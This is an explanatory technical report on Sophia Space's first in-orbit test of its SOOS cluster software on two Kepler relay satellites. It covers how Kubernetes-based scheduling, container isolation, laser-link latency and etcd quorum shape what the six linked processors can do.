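# Sophia Space's orbital computing software on Kepler's satellites

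## What Sophia Space did on Kepler's satellites

The Sophia Orbital Operating System, or SOOS, is software that pools the computing power of several satellites. Its maker, the California startup Sophia Space, announced in November 2026 that SOOS had run in space for the first time. Sophia Space has no satellites in orbit, so it used those of Kepler Communications, a Canadian company that relays other operators' data by laser. According to the trade news site Mediasat, the software linked processors on two Kepler satellites into a single network, with data passing between the satellites by laser.

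Linking a handful of small computers into one network takes an afternoon on the ground but is harder in orbit. There, the computers are on separate spacecraft, power and cooling are scarce, and nobody can restart a frozen machine by hand.

Mediasat and EconoTimes' *Sophia Space Begins In-Orbit Trial of Software on Kepler Satellites* (2026) date the announcement to 18 November, while Sophia Space (2026) dated its own release 19 November. Time zones explain the difference. The PR Newswire release is time-stamped 05:41 Coordinated Universal Time on the 19th, which was 9:41 p.m. on the 18th at the company's headquarters in Pasadena. The company has not given the date of the test itself.

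### The two companies

Leon Alkalai, a former fellow at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, founded Sophia Space in 2023, according to GeekWire, and is now its chief technology officer. His co-founder, Rob DeMillo, is chief executive and the source of most public information about the test. The company's larger aim is to build TILE, a module that combines solar cells, processors and a surface that radiates heat into space. No TILE has flown yet. SOOS, the software that Sophia Space wants to run on these modules, could go up first because it also works on other companies' computers. The startup has raised a little over $22 million so far, according to ServerNews, a Russian site citing Data Center Dynamics.

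Kepler, the Toronto company whose equipment Sophia Space used, is much bigger than Sophia Space. It has launched 33 satellites, and on 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Sophia Space's announcement, it closed a $430 million funding round. That brought its outside funding to more than $650 million (Deutscher, 2026, *Satellite developer Kepler raises $430M in funding*), about thirty times Sophia Space's.

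Kepler relays data for satellites in low Earth orbit, the band of space up to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground. A satellite there circles the planet in roughly two hours or less, so it passes out of sight of any one antenna within minutes. It can normally send data down only while one of its operator's antennas is in view. Deutscher says a satellite is within range of an antenna for a few minutes a day, so large files can take several days to arrive. With Kepler's service, a customer's satellite sends its data to a nearby Kepler satellite, and the data passes from one Kepler satellite to the next until it reaches one with a ground station below it. Kepler announced commercial service on 24 August (IC News, *Kepler expands real-time space operations infrastructure*), about three months before SOOS made its debut.

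### The satellites and their computers

Kepler's relay satellites, which the company calls Tranche 1, hosted the test. A SpaceX Falcon 9 launched the ten satellites, each weighing about 300 kilograms, from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California on 11 January 2026, according to Kepler Communications' *Kepler Successfully Launches First Tranche of Optical Relay Satellites* (2026). (Deutscher counts 12 relay satellites, but Kepler's own announcements consistently give ten.) Via Satellite (2026) reported before the launch that they were going to a dusk-dawn sun-synchronous orbit. A satellite in this orbit stays close to the line between day and night, so its solar panels are in sunlight nearly all the time, which helps when running processors around the clock.

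The satellites communicate over optical links, in which one satellite points a laser at another and a receiver there turns the changing light back into data. Each satellite has at least four terminals for such links, according to Kepler Communications' *Kepler Announces Launch Date for First Tranche of Optical Satellites* (2025), and the ten route traffic among themselves using the Internet Protocol, the addressing scheme that computers on Earth use. This helps new software like SOOS, because networking software written for the ground can still reach other computers through ordinary network addresses.

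Kepler announced on 16 March 2026 that it had put the computers on its satellites into service. Kepler Communications' *Kepler Deploys First Space-Based, Scalable Cloud Infrastructure Powered by NVIDIA* (2026) lists 40 Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, or four per satellite. A Jetson Orin is a complete computer that fits in the palm of a hand. It has its own graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once and so suits AI. Engineers usually put these modules into robots, drones and vehicles. Kepler calls the capability "introductory", which seems fair, since each module draws a few tens of watts at most and a single GPU in a modern data center can draw a kilowatt.

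Modules of this size are good for inference, which means running a trained AI model on new data. A model trained to recognize ships can find them in a new satellite image on modest hardware, though training it takes far more computing power. Edge computing means doing such work close to where the data originates instead of sending the data to a distant data center. In orbit, it is useful largely because bandwidth is limited. DeMillo told the space-business outlet Payload that satellites now gather terabytes or petabytes of data and "throw most of it out" because they have too little processing on board and too poor a connection to Earth. Sending a list of ships and their positions takes a tiny fraction of the bandwidth needed to send the images.

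Kepler lets several customers use the computers at the same time and promises to keep their work separate. A common tool for this is the container, which packages an application with everything it needs so that it runs the same way on any suitable computer and is isolated from the other applications there. In the same March announcement, Kepler Communications described a platform that could run a job on one module or several and move work elsewhere if a computer became unavailable, which sounds much like SOOS. Mediasat describes SOOS as an additional layer that coordinates Kepler's processors across satellites, but neither company's announcement explains where Kepler's own software stops and Sophia Space's begins.

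### What the companies agreed in April

Sophia Space and Kepler announced their agreement on 13 April 2026, when the satellites had been in orbit for three months. Kepler had 18 customers by then, and Sophia Space was the newest, according to The American Bazaar. The plan for the software was quite specific. Sophia Space would upload SOOS to one Kepler satellite and try to configure it across six GPUs on two spacecraft. Payload's *Sophia Space and Kepler Sign Agreement to Demo ODC Tech* supplies a deadline, the end of the year, and a restriction: on Kepler's network SOOS would stay inside an isolated container. (ODC stands for orbital data center, a large computing facility in space that would do work data centers on Earth do now.)

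The container was an obvious precaution for Kepler. Its satellites carry customers' traffic, and no operator wants an outsider's unproven software near the programs that steer the spacecraft. Despite its name, SOOS in a container is not an operating system in the everyday sense, because it doesn't control the machine's hardware directly as Windows or Linux does. It runs on top of an operating system that is already there. If SOOS stayed in its container as planned, Kepler's own software kept running the modules, and SOOS managed the work that Sophia Space placed on them.

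The companies ran the SOOS software on six processors on two satellites, as they had said they would, about six weeks before the end of the year.

The planned hardware is harder to account for. SpaceNews' *Sophia and Kepler to marry orbital compute with optical links* (2026) reported that Sophia Space would begin deploying "edge compute nodes" on Kepler satellites in late 2026. Norris's *Sophia To Collaborate With Kepler On Orbital Demonstration* described both software and hardware in orbit, starting the same year. The November announcement covers only software, running on processors that Kepler had launched ten months earlier. No Sophia Space hardware reached orbit on a new Kepler satellite in the meantime. Kepler reported a total of 33 satellites launched in both January and November, and its next relay satellites are due in 2028.

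The April wording may have been loose. A node is one computer in a cluster, a group of computers that software manages as a single pool, so a Kepler module running SOOS could count as a Sophia Space node. Or the companies may have intended to demonstrate hardware and postponed it. They have not said which. Either way, the April reports are not evidence that Sophia Space's own computers have flown on Kepler's satellites.

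The companies' April plans also included "high-volume workloads across multiple spacecraft", according to their release as quoted by SpaceNews, and a demonstration of computing for several customers at once. Sophia Space reported neither in November.

### The test, step by step

DeMillo described the test to Payload, and Mediasat relayed his account. Sophia Space first uploaded an alpha version of SOOS (an early build ready for testing but not for general use) to a single processor on one Kepler satellite. The software installed itself, checked that it was working, and then copied itself onto two more processors aboard the same satellite. The three formed a local network. DeMillo calls SOOS a "cooperative" operating system, meaning that each copy runs on its own processor and keeps track of the other copies on its local network. SOOS uses Kubernetes, an open-source program widely used in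 data centers on Earth, to deploy and run applications across the group.

Sophia Space kept the satellite's fourth processor in reserve as a fail-safe, presumably to take over if one of the other three failed.

SOOS then went over the optical link to a second Kepler satellite and repeated the procedure there, using three processors and keeping the fourth in reserve. It must have sent a copy of itself, since the purpose was to have SOOS running at both ends of the link, although Mediasat's word "jumped" could suggest that it left the first satellite. At the end, six of the eight processors on the two satellites were running SOOS and two were standing by. The other eight satellites of Tranche 1, with their 32 processors, were not involved.

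Sophia Space uploaded SOOS once, and the software made the other five copies itself. Three of those copies went to a spacecraft to which, by DeMillo's account, the company had sent nothing directly. This saves little effort with six computers, but it would save a great deal in the large constellations that Sophia Space hopes to build one day, where ground crews could not sensibly install and check every copy by hand. It is less clear how much of this happened without human help. The test ran in stages, and DeMillo does not specify whether the software moved from each stage to the next on its own or waited for an engineer in Pasadena to approve the step.

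Sophia Space defined success as passing data between the two spacecraft. DeMillo called anything beyond that "whipped cream on top of the pie". The test succeeded by the company's definition.

DeMillo's criterion is a modest standard, though, because a system could meet it without the six processors ever doing useful work together. Kepler's satellites routinely exchange data by laser, since that is the service Kepler sells. The new step was that copies of SOOS at both ends of the link made contact and joined their processors into one network. According to ServerNews, Sophia Space plans to extend SOOS and demonstrate increasingly complex distributed workloads, so whatever ran in November was probably simple.

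Sophia Space's release supports the outline of this account. In it, Alkalai congratulates both companies' teams on running the functions of a distributed operating system over several spacecraft, with "multiple GPUs on each satellite", and Sophia Space describes the spacecraft as connected by optical links. EconoTimes wrote that the announcement did not confirm Payload's report of several processors on each of two spacecraft and of software moving between them. This is slightly too strict about the processors, which Alkalai mentions, but otherwise right. The number of satellites, the three processors out of four and the order of the steps all come from DeMillo.

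A Russian article on the technology site iXBT, *Спутники научились объединять вычислительные мощности прямо на орбите* (2026), gives the same sequence as Mediasat, but this adds little because both articles appear to draw on the same interview. The public account of the test comes from Sophia Space, which ran it, and includes no data that an outsider could check. Still, there is no particular reason to disbelieve DeMillo. The result matches a plan that was public seven months earlier, and Kepler, which would know, endorsed the announcement. Caitlin Marsh, president of Kepler's American arm, called the collaboration "an early step".

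### What the company has not published

The release contains no measurements at all. Sophia Space has left the following open:

- Which two satellites it used, when the run began and how long it lasted. A network that held together for ten minutes is a different achievement from one that held for ten days.
- Which applications ran, if any did. Sophia Space lists missile warning, disaster response, weather intelligence and manufacturing in zero gravity among the possible uses of SOOS, and the April agreement named weather forecasting and space domain awareness, which means keeping track of objects in orbit. The company has not said that it tried any of these in November, or that SOOS ran an AI model of any kind.
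- How fast data moved between the two satellites, how long messages took to arrive, and how much of the optical link's capacity Kepler made available.
- How hard the processors worked, and how much power they drew and how hot they became in doing so.
- Whether anything went wrong. Alkalai credits the team with demonstrating functions essential for "fault tolerance", and the surest way to show that a system tolerates faults is to let it meet one, by accident or on purpose. Sophia Space has not said whether a processor failed or restarted during the run, whether the link dropped, or whether either of the two reserve processors ever had to take over.

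## How the software joins several processors into one computer

An operating system is the software that manages a computer's hardware and shares it among programs. It controls which program uses the processor at each moment, gives each program its own area of memory, and handles every request to read a file, send data or use the GPU. Most of the world's servers run Linux. Nvidia supplies a version of it for Jetson modules, so Kepler's modules probably run it too. SOOS ran in a container, which has no kernel (the core of an operating system) of its own, so it relied on the kernel of the machine it ran on.

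Nobody has suggested that SOOS steered Kepler's satellites, although its name could also suggest flight software, which points a spacecraft, charges its battery and switches equipment off when power runs short. Operators usually keep flight software on a separate computer from the one that runs experiments or customers' programs. The European Space Agency's OPS-SAT, a small satellite that flew from 2019 to 2024 so that outsiders could try out new control software, shows why. According to ESA's *OPS SAT*, the experimenters' computer ran Linux and could control the entire satellite, but a second system watched it and could take back control at any moment. The second system also monitored the power use and temperature of the experimenters' processor.

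On Kepler's satellites, SOOS mostly did the work of a cluster manager. A cluster manager decides which of several computers runs each program, and restarts the program on another computer if the first one fails.

### The functions Sophia Space advertises

Sophia Space describes a broader role for SOOS. The fullest list comes from Aerospace America, which covered a talk by DeMillo in January 2026: SOOS schedules processes, manages heat distribution, upgrades firmware (the low-level software built into a device), installs security patches and routes around failed tiles, all without human help. Payload's *Sophia Space Raises $10M for Build Orbital Data Center Tech* called the system "AI-assisted" and quoted DeMillo as saying it does "basically everything that an IT person would do". Neither article explains what the AI does.

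These functions belong to different kinds of software, and SOOS could not have performed all of them from a container on another company's satellite.

| Function | Kind of software that normally does it | Possible from a container on Kepler's satellites? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Cluster manager (choosing a processor); operating system (sharing one processor among programs) | Yes, for choosing a processor |
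| Spreading heat | Cluster manager, using each machine's temperature readings | Yes, if Kepler provides the readings |
| Firmware updates | Operating system of each machine | Only with Kepler's permission |
| Security patches | Cluster manager (for applications); operating system (for itself) | Yes for applications and SOOS, no for Kepler's Linux |
| Routing around failed units | Cluster manager | Yes |

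Heat is the most unusual item. Moving a job from a hot processor to a cool one is simple in principle, but Kubernetes, which SOOS uses to run applications, doesn't consider temperature by default. *Cluster Architecture*, in the project's official documentation, lists the factors its scheduler uses, including how much processing and memory a job needs, where its data is, whether it would interfere with other jobs, and deadlines. Operators can replace the scheduler with their own, so Sophia Space may well have added temperature as a factor.

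On a TILE, SOOS would also come closer to the work of flight software. According to Aerospace America, a TILE's solar cell has to power both the processors and the heating that keeps its batteries and memory warm enough. By deciding how hard the processors work, SOOS would therefore also decide how the spacecraft uses its power, a decision Kepler makes on its own satellites.

### The parts of Kubernetes

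Sophia Space has published very little about how SOOS works internally, but Kubernetes is open-source and thoroughly documented. A Kubernetes cluster consists of nodes, which run the applications, and a control plane, which records what should be running and assigns it to nodes. Kubernetes manages containers in units called pods. A pod usually holds one container and always runs on a single node.

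Engineers send their requests to the control plane's API server, and the other parts of Kubernetes communicate through it. It uses a database called etcd to record which applications should run, which nodes exist, and which pod is on which node. Only the API server reads and writes that database directly, according to LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?*, so the other parts all work from the same records.

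The scheduler finds pods that have no node yet and assigns each to a suitable one. The kubelet, a small program on every node, gets its assignments from the API server, has the node's container software start the pods' containers, and reports on their health.

A controller is a loop that compares the cluster's desired state with its actual state and acts to make the two match. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares this to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off until the room reaches the temperature you set. In Kubernetes, the setting might be "two copies of this program should be running". If the controller finds only one, it sends the API server a request to create another pod. If it finds three, it sends a request to delete one. Kubernetes runs many such loops continuously, each managing one kind of object.

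This suits a machine that nobody can visit. Engineers do not have to write separate recovery procedures for a crashed program, a frozen processor and a botched update, because the loop treats each as a difference between what should be running and what is. The Kubernetes documentation says that a cluster may never reach a stable state, and that this doesn't matter as long as the controllers can keep making useful changes.

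### From request to restart

Suppose a satellite has three nodes, A, B and C, with the control plane on A. A customer wants a program that finds ships in new images. With Kubernetes' standard settings, events would go like this:

1. An engineer sends the API server a short file asking for one running copy of the ship finder, with a GPU and four gigabytes of memory. The API server checks the file and stores it in etcd.
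2. A controller compares the records with reality. One copy should be running and none is, so it asks the API server to create a pod.
3. The scheduler finds a pod without a node. Node A has too little memory free, since it also runs the control plane, so the scheduler assigns the pod to B.
4. The kubelet on B picks up the assignment, starts the container and reports that it is running. The ship finder begins work.
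5. Node B freezes. Until then its kubelet had sent a sign of life, called a heartbeat, every 10 seconds. After 50 seconds without one, the control plane marks the node's condition as unknown (Kubernetes' *Node Status* gives both figures) and places no new work there.
6. The control plane waits another five minutes in case B comes back, a default described in Kubernetes' *Nodes*. Then it removes the pod from B. A controller finds that no copy is running and requests a new one, the scheduler assigns it to C, and the kubelet on C starts it.

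No one on the ground has to do anything after the first step, but the recovery takes almost six minutes, during which a satellite in low Earth orbit passes over more than 2,000 kilometers of ground. A ship finder that was due to search the Strait of Gibraltar would restart over a different area. Operators can shorten both waiting times, but the software would then move programs needlessly whenever a node is slow to respond. Sophia Space has not published the settings it used. If only the program crashes and B stays healthy, recovery is much quicker, because the kubelet on B restarts the container in place.

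When Kubernetes restarts the program on node C, any progress not saved outside node B is lost. If the images it was searching were stored only on B, the new copy has nothing to search. Node C also needs the program's container, which can be several gigabytes if it includes an AI model, so it makes sense to store a copy on board instead of sending it up from Earth after each failure.

Some of the standard rules work badly in a very small cluster. In clusters of up to 50 nodes, Kubernetes stops removing pods from failed nodes once 55% or more of the nodes are unhealthy. This makes sense on the ground, because when that many nodes stop responding, a network fault is more likely than dozens of computers failing at once. But in a three-node cluster, two failures are enough to pass the threshold, at 67%. If B and C both failed, Kubernetes would leave C's programs assigned to C, even if A had room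 for them.

Kubernetes pools the three nodes, so it can assign a pod to any of them, but each pod runs on one node and uses only that node's memory and GPU. An AI model too large for one Jetson Orin can't use all three unless its developers have written it to run in pieces that exchange data over the network. This limit hardly matters for many small jobs, such as searching a few hundred images for ships, because each node can take a share of the images.

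### What DeMillo means by "cooperative"

If node A fails in this example, the ship finder keeps running on B, but nothing can place new work or replace a program that has stopped. Many small clusters still work this way. According to the Kubernetes documentation, setup scripts typically put the whole control plane on one machine for simplicity. The kubelets on the other nodes take their instructions from that machine and don't need information about each other.

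Each copy of SOOS has information about the others, which is why DeMillo calls the system "cooperative". (This is unrelated to the cooperative multitasking of early Windows and Macintosh systems, in which each program had to hand the processor back voluntarily.) The advantage is that no single processor is indispensable. If every copy has a list of the others, the copies still running after a failure can find each other and keep working.

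Besides keeping a list of members, the processors in a cluster have to coordinate their response to a failure. When one stops responding, the remaining two must agree on which of them starts the replacement, or both might do it. Kubernetes can solve this by running its control plane on several nodes, each with a copy of etcd, and accepting a change to the records only when a majority of the copies agree. SOOS may do this with the three processors on each satellite. DeMillo's description also fits ordinary Kubernetes with one controlling node, plus Sophia's own software to track the members and appoint a new controlling node when the old one fails.

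Another option is to keep the control plane on Earth, where computers are cheap and engineers can reach them. In *KubeSpace*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ground stations controlling satellites that keep moving from one station's area to the next. In ordinary Kubernetes, a node has to leave one cluster before it joins another, and its containers stop in the meantime. They simulated a constellation modeled on SpaceX's Starlink, with two control stations on the equator. Each satellite changed stations 28 times a day on average, which stopped its applications for a total of about six minutes a day. Zhao and colleagues built a modified version that hands satellites over without stopping their applications. A control plane on the satellite avoids the problem entirely, because the processors on one spacecraft stay together.

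SOOS appears to work this way, because it formed its network on the first satellite before it crossed to the second. Its release describes the service as "managed Kubernetes", which cloud companies use to mean that they run the control plane for the customer, but the term doesn't specify where the control plane is.

Sophia Space has not said which version of Kubernetes SOOS contains, how many nodes run its control plane, or whether the six processors formed one Kubernetes cluster or two connected clusters. The last question matters most because a single cluster has to keep one set of records consistent across the laser link, while two clusters can operate independently. *Ground-Side Mission Plan Compilation with Policy-as-Code Guardrails for Cloud-Native Satellite Platforms* (Tsai and Chung, 2026) found that Kepler had not publicly specified the software that manages its Jetson modules when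 it announced them in March.

Neither company has described how SOOS ran Kubernetes inside Kepler's container or what permissions Kepler allowed it. Engineers run Kubernetes inside containers mostly for testing, and the outer container usually needs wider permissions than an ordinary application gets. Each extra permission would weaken the barrier between SOOS and the rest of the machine.

### Who controls what

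When a customer rents computing power from Sophia Space on a Kepler satellite, three organizations have software on the same spacecraft.

Kepler owns and flies the satellite, operates its lasers, divides up the electricity and decides what may run on its processors. According to The American Bazaar, chief executive Mina Mitry sees Kepler as infrastructure for applications in space, not as a data center business. But Kepler also sells computing directly. ExecutiveBiz's *Kepler Launches Commercial Optical Data Relay Service* describes how customers can run their own sensors and applications on its satellites. Sophia Space therefore rents computing capacity from Kepler and offers it to its own customers.

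Within the space Kepler gives it, Sophia Space controls the platform. It decides which customers' containers SOOS accepts, how much of a processor each gets and when to update the platform. The customer controls the program, the AI model in it and how the results are used.

This division can cause trouble when power is short. If Kepler switches off a module to save its battery without sending a warning, SOOS cannot distinguish the shutdown from a breakdown. It would then restart the lost programs on the remaining modules, which would draw more power just when Kepler wants to use less. On the ground, a cloud company avoids this problem by owning both the building and the platform. In orbit, Kepler and Sophia Space need an agreed way to pass such warnings, and they may have one.

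Containers keep customers' applications apart. Linux lets a program in a container access its own files, processes and network connections but not those of other containers. Linux can also cap how much memory and processor time each container uses, so that one customer's faulty program doesn't use up what the others need. On Kepler's satellites, SOOS would run inside Kepler's container, and each customer's application would run in a separate container within that one.

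All these containers share one Linux kernel, so a hostile program that exploits certain kernel flaws can break out of its container and reach everything else on the machine. The kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code, and researchers regularly find flaws in it. Cloud companies patch these quickly. In orbit, only Kepler can patch the kernel, and it has good reason to do so slowly, because a failed update could disable a computer that no technician can reach.

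Sophia Space could lower the risk by giving customers who do not trust each other separate modules. In Kubernetes, an operator can do this by labeling the nodes and restricting each application to nodes with a certain label. A program that broke out of its container would then share its module with no other customer's application, though it could still try to attack other customers' applications over the network. However, with three working processors, a satellite could serve at most three such customers, and there would be fewer free nodes for restarting applications after a failure.

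Sophia Space's latest release mentions "built-in security capabilities" but gives no details. EdgeIR's *Armada and Sophia Space launch earth-to-orbit edge AI platform* covered an earlier joint offering that combined SOOS and TILE with Armada's data centers on the ground. The companies promised end-to-end encryption and a zero-trust framework, which checks every request, even one from inside the network. Encryption protects data on its way between computers, but while a program is using that data, it does little against another user who has broken into the same kernel.

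### Stricter walls and earlier checks

Applications don't share a kernel in SpaceOS, an operating system for satellites' payload computers. Parsimoni, the company building it, hopes it will lead to an app store for satellites, according to Creative Destruction Lab's *Parsimoni*. SpaceOS packages each application as a unikernel, a program combined with only the parts of an operating system it needs. A program that never writes to a disk, for example, is packaged without the code for disks. Each unikernel runs in its own virtual machine, and a relatively small program called a hypervisor keeps these machines apart. A hostile program could reach the others only by exploiting a flaw in the hypervisor, which has far fewer places to attack than Linux does.

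The packages are also small. *SpaceOS*, a case study on the website of the programming language OCaml, describes a trial with an Earth-observation program from the French company Thales. As a unikernel, the program took up a twentieth of the space it had needed as a Linux container, a useful saving when every update has to be sent up by radio. The case study gives no absolute sizes, and its publisher has an interest in the result because SpaceOS uses OCaml. OCaml also rules out many common memory errors, which cause a large share of security holes. Thales wrote its program in C, which lacks this protection, so OCaml makes the operating system parts around the program safer but not the program itself.

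Ordinary containers suit Sophia Space because they are convenient for customers. A customer can send the container it already runs in a data center to orbit with few changes, provided it works on a Jetson's type of processor. Unikernels take more adapting, especially for software that uses a GPU, because Nvidia writes its drivers for full operating systems such as Linux. That convenience matters to a company looking for its first customers. The case for unikernels would be stronger if Sophia Space began to rent the same processor to unrelated customers, or to run missile-warning software alongside commercial weather models.

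Unikernels can be used with Kubernetes. ORCHIDE, a European Union research project led by Thales Alenia Space from December 2023 to May 2026, specified a system for Earth-observation satellites that uses both. Tsai and Chung describe its design, in which K3s, a lightweight version of Kubernetes, manages the cluster and a program called Argo Workflows runs jobs in the right order. The applications can run as unikernels under a hypervisor, and software called vAccel gives them access to GPUs. The hardware ORCHIDE chose includes the Jetson Orin, so a design that isolates applications more strongly than containers do is at least conceivable on the kind of computer Kepler flies. It would require maintaining more software, and more could go wrong in orbit.

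ORCHIDE also differs from SOOS in how it receives work. Its onboard software follows a mission plan from the ground, a timetable that might have the satellite photograph a stretch of sea at 10:30, search the picture for ships and send down the results at 10:42. The software does not check the plan before carrying it out, and the project has not released a tool for checking plans on the ground. Tsai and Chung wrote one. Before a plan is sent up, their tool tests it against ten rules, four from ORCHIDE's documents and six of their own. One rule rejects a download scheduled for a time when no ground station is in view. Another rejects a step that needs a GPU but names no alternative, since that step could hold up everything after it if the GPU is unavailable.

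The checker caught all seven kinds of deliberate error that Tsai and Chung tried, and it took about a second and a half to process a plan with 1,000 events. They tested it on a computer on the ground and could not try it with ORCHIDE's onboard software, which is not public, so they used the project's documents to infer what damage a bad plan would do in orbit. The inference is reasonable, because an operator that reaches its satellite for only a few minutes at a time could waste an entire pass correcting a typing error.

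This argument is weaker on Kepler's network, because the laser relays let an operator reach a satellite far more often and send a correction soon after a mistake. But a check that takes seconds on a cheap computer is still worth having if it keeps a job that can never finish from tying up one of six processors. Sophia Space has not said whether it checks customers' containers before sending them up. ESA required experimenters' software to pass certain checks before loading it onto OPS-SAT, even though the satellite existed to let them take risks.

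## What changes when the cluster spans two moving satellites

The three processors aboard one Kepler satellite are about as close together as servers in a rack. When SOOS expanded to the second satellite, it gained three more, but these were probably thousands of kilometers away, connected by a laser link that also carries Kepler's customer traffic. Cluster software usually assumes that messages arrive in well under a millisecond and that the network rarely fails. Messages between satellites take longer than that, and it is risky to assume the link will rarely fail, which limits what the six processors can do together.

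### The ring and its lasers

Kepler's optical terminals follow a standard from the US Space Development Agency, which buys military satellites from several manufacturers. The standard fixes details such as the laser's wavelength and how two terminals find each other, so equipment from different companies can connect. Kepler's *Optical Inter-Satellite Link* describes an early trial on two prototype satellites, with terminals from the German company Tesat. Engineers communicated with multiple satellites over a single link to the ground, using standard internet protocols. The prototypes exchanged terabytes of data in runs lasting from seconds to hours, according to SpaceNews.

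Kepler's chief executive, Mina Mitry, told SpaceNews that the first ten operational satellites, including one spare, would form a complete ring around the Earth. That leaves nine working positions, 40 degrees apart.

Public tracking data fit this plan. Catalogs list the Tranche 1 satellites as AETHER. On 21 September 2026, three of them crossed the equator heading north at 06:29:00, 06:39:55 and 06:50:35 UTC, according to Satcat's *AETHER-6*, *AETHER-9* and *AETHER-8*. The average gap is about 10.8 minutes, which is a ninth of the 96.9-minute orbit, or 40 degrees. Positions calculated from N2YO's *AETHER-4* and *AETHER-11* in October also fall on multiples of 40 degrees.

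The tenth satellite may be AETHER-7. Sonik's *AETHER-7* puts its average altitude about two kilometers below that of AETHER-3, and a lower satellite circles the Earth slightly faster. At that difference, it would gain a little over two degrees a day on the others and pass one of them about every 17 days. AETHER-7 is probably the spare, though it could have been moving to a permanent position.

Sonik's *AETHER-3* gives an altitude of about 608 kilometers and a distance of 6,986 kilometers from the center of the Earth. The straight line between two neighbors is therefore 2 × 6,986 × sin 20°, or about 4,780 kilometers. Light covers that in 15.9 milliseconds, so a question and its answer take at least 32. (Ten evenly spaced satellites would be about 4,300 kilometers apart, with a delay of 14 milliseconds.)

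At its lowest point, the beam is nearly 190 kilometers above the ground, far above any cloud. A satellite two positions away is hidden behind the Earth, so data for it has to go through the satellite in between. Each satellite has at least four terminals and needs only two to connect to the neighbors ahead and behind, so the others can serve customers.

Sophia Space has not said which two satellites it used. If they were neighbors in the ring, the distance between them hardly changed during the test, since both moved at the same speed along the same nearly circular orbit. If one was AETHER-7, they could have been much closer together.

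### How much the link can carry

Kepler (2025) advertises link speeds of up to 2.5 gigabits per second in each direction. At that rate, a language model with ten billion parameters stored at one byte each, or about 10 gigabytes, takes 32 seconds to transfer. A real transfer would take longer because other customers use the link and error correction takes up some of its capacity.

The connections between GPUs in a large data center are much faster. The table gives the best case for each:

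| Connection | Rate in each direction | Time to send 10 gigabytes | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler's laser link between neighbors | 2.5 gigabits per second | 32 seconds | 16 milliseconds |
| Fast network link between AI servers | 400 gigabits per second | 0.2 seconds | A few microseconds |
| Nvidia's NVLink between Blackwell GPUs in one rack | 7,200 gigabits per second | 0.01 seconds | About a microsecond |

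Jetson modules, however, have built-in Ethernet ports rather than data-center connections. These ports run at 1 or 10 gigabits per second, depending on the model. If Kepler uses them to connect the modules inside a satellite, the laser link between satellites is about as fast as the wiring inside them. The bigger difference is delay, since a message between two modules on the same satellite should take well under a millisecond.

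Kepler's next satellites, due in 2028, will have optical terminals capable of up to 100 gigabits per second, ExecutiveBiz reported. At that rate, they would send the same 10 gigabytes in 0.8 seconds. Kepler has promised that the new terminals will work with the older generation, though a connection between the two would presumably run at the older terminal's speed.

The only way to shorten the delay is to fly the satellites closer together, as Google plans to do with its own linked satellites. No terminal can shorten it, because the signal already travels at the speed of light.

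### Moving jobs and splitting models

Sending an entire job to another satellite suits this link well, because the data crosses once and the delay hardly matters. *YUHENG-OS* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study of software for large satellite clusters, models a typical task as 5 gigabytes of images from several sources that onboard processing reduces to 20 megabytes. Kepler's link would carry the images to a neighboring satellite in 16 seconds and could return the results in less than a tenth of a second.

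For each job, a good scheduler would compare the wait for the first satellite's processors with the time needed to send the images to the second. If the first satellite's processors are busy for the next ten minutes and the second's are idle, sending the images saves more than nine minutes. If the first satellite will be free in ten seconds, waiting is faster. The scheduler would also check whether the second satellite already has the program, because an AI model can be larger than the images it searches.

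Splitting one AI model between two satellites is harder. A language model generates its answer one word fragment at a time. To produce each fragment, it passes a long list of numbers through a series of layers, each of which transforms the list. In data centers, engineers often split every layer across several GPUs so they can all work on the same fragment at once. The GPUs then have to combine their partial results, usually twice per layer, and none can continue until it receives the others' results.

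A model with 32 layers needs 64 such exchanges per fragment. The delays total less than a millisecond between GPUs in one rack. Between neighboring Kepler satellites, they total 64 × 15.9 milliseconds, or just over a second, even if both satellites send at the same moment. A 150-word answer has about 200 fragments, so the user would wait nearly three and a half minutes for signals to travel, plus the processors' calculation time.

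A faster laser link would barely help. If each exchange consists of 4,096 two-byte numbers, which is typical for a model of this size, Kepler's current link transmits it in 26 microseconds. Raising the link's speed from 2.5 to 100 gigabits per second would therefore save less than two milliseconds of the one second lost on each fragment.

Splitting the model once, between layers, adds far less delay. The first satellite runs layers 1 to 16 and sends the resulting numbers to the second, which runs layers 17 to 32 and sends back the finished fragment. The signal crosses the link twice per fragment instead of 64 times. This adds 32 milliseconds per fragment, or about six seconds for the 150-word answer, which many users would accept.

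This arrangement saves memory, because each satellite stores only half the model, but it doesn't make a single answer faster. The second half of the model cannot start until the first half has finished, so one satellite is always idle unless several requests are in progress at once. Each satellite had three processors running SOOS, so Sophia Space could first split a large model among those three with almost no delay. Using the laser link makes sense only when a model is too big for all three together.

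Splitting a model between satellites slows image recognition less. A ship finder usually passes each image through its layers once, so a single split adds about 16 milliseconds per image, plus the time to send the intermediate numbers. It would usually still be simpler to install a complete ship finder on each satellite and give each one half of the images.

### When neither satellite has a majority

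The link also carries the messages that keep the cluster's records consistent. The cluster stores these records in a database called etcd, and the nodes that hold a copy of it are called voting members. One of them, the leader, sends each proposed change to the others and makes it final once a majority of all voting members, including itself, has stored it. This majority is called the quorum. Any two majorities share at least one member, so two separate groups can never approve contradictory changes.

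The rule works poorly when two satellites have equal numbers of voting members. Suppose SOOS formed one cluster from all six processors and gave each of them a vote. A majority of six is four. Call the processors on the first satellite A, B and C, and those on the second D, E and F, with A as leader. If the two satellites lose contact, this happens:

1. A proposes a change. B and C store it, which makes three votes including A's own. A cannot reach a fourth member, so the change never becomes final.
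2. D, E and F no longer receive the leader's regular signals. With etcd's default settings, they try to elect a new leader after a second or so. The election also takes four votes, and they have three.
3. Both satellites keep running the programs they already had. A program that crashes can restart on the same processor. But neither satellite can accept a new job or replace a processor that has frozen.
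4. When contact returns, the six elect a leader within seconds and carry on.

A one-minute interruption does little harm unless something else fails during that minute. Permanently losing a satellite is worse. If the second satellite breaks down, the three healthy processors on the first can't make any more changes until an engineer rebuilds the database from a surviving copy. They would have continued as before if they had formed their own cluster, so in this arrangement adding a second satellite makes the first one less reliable.

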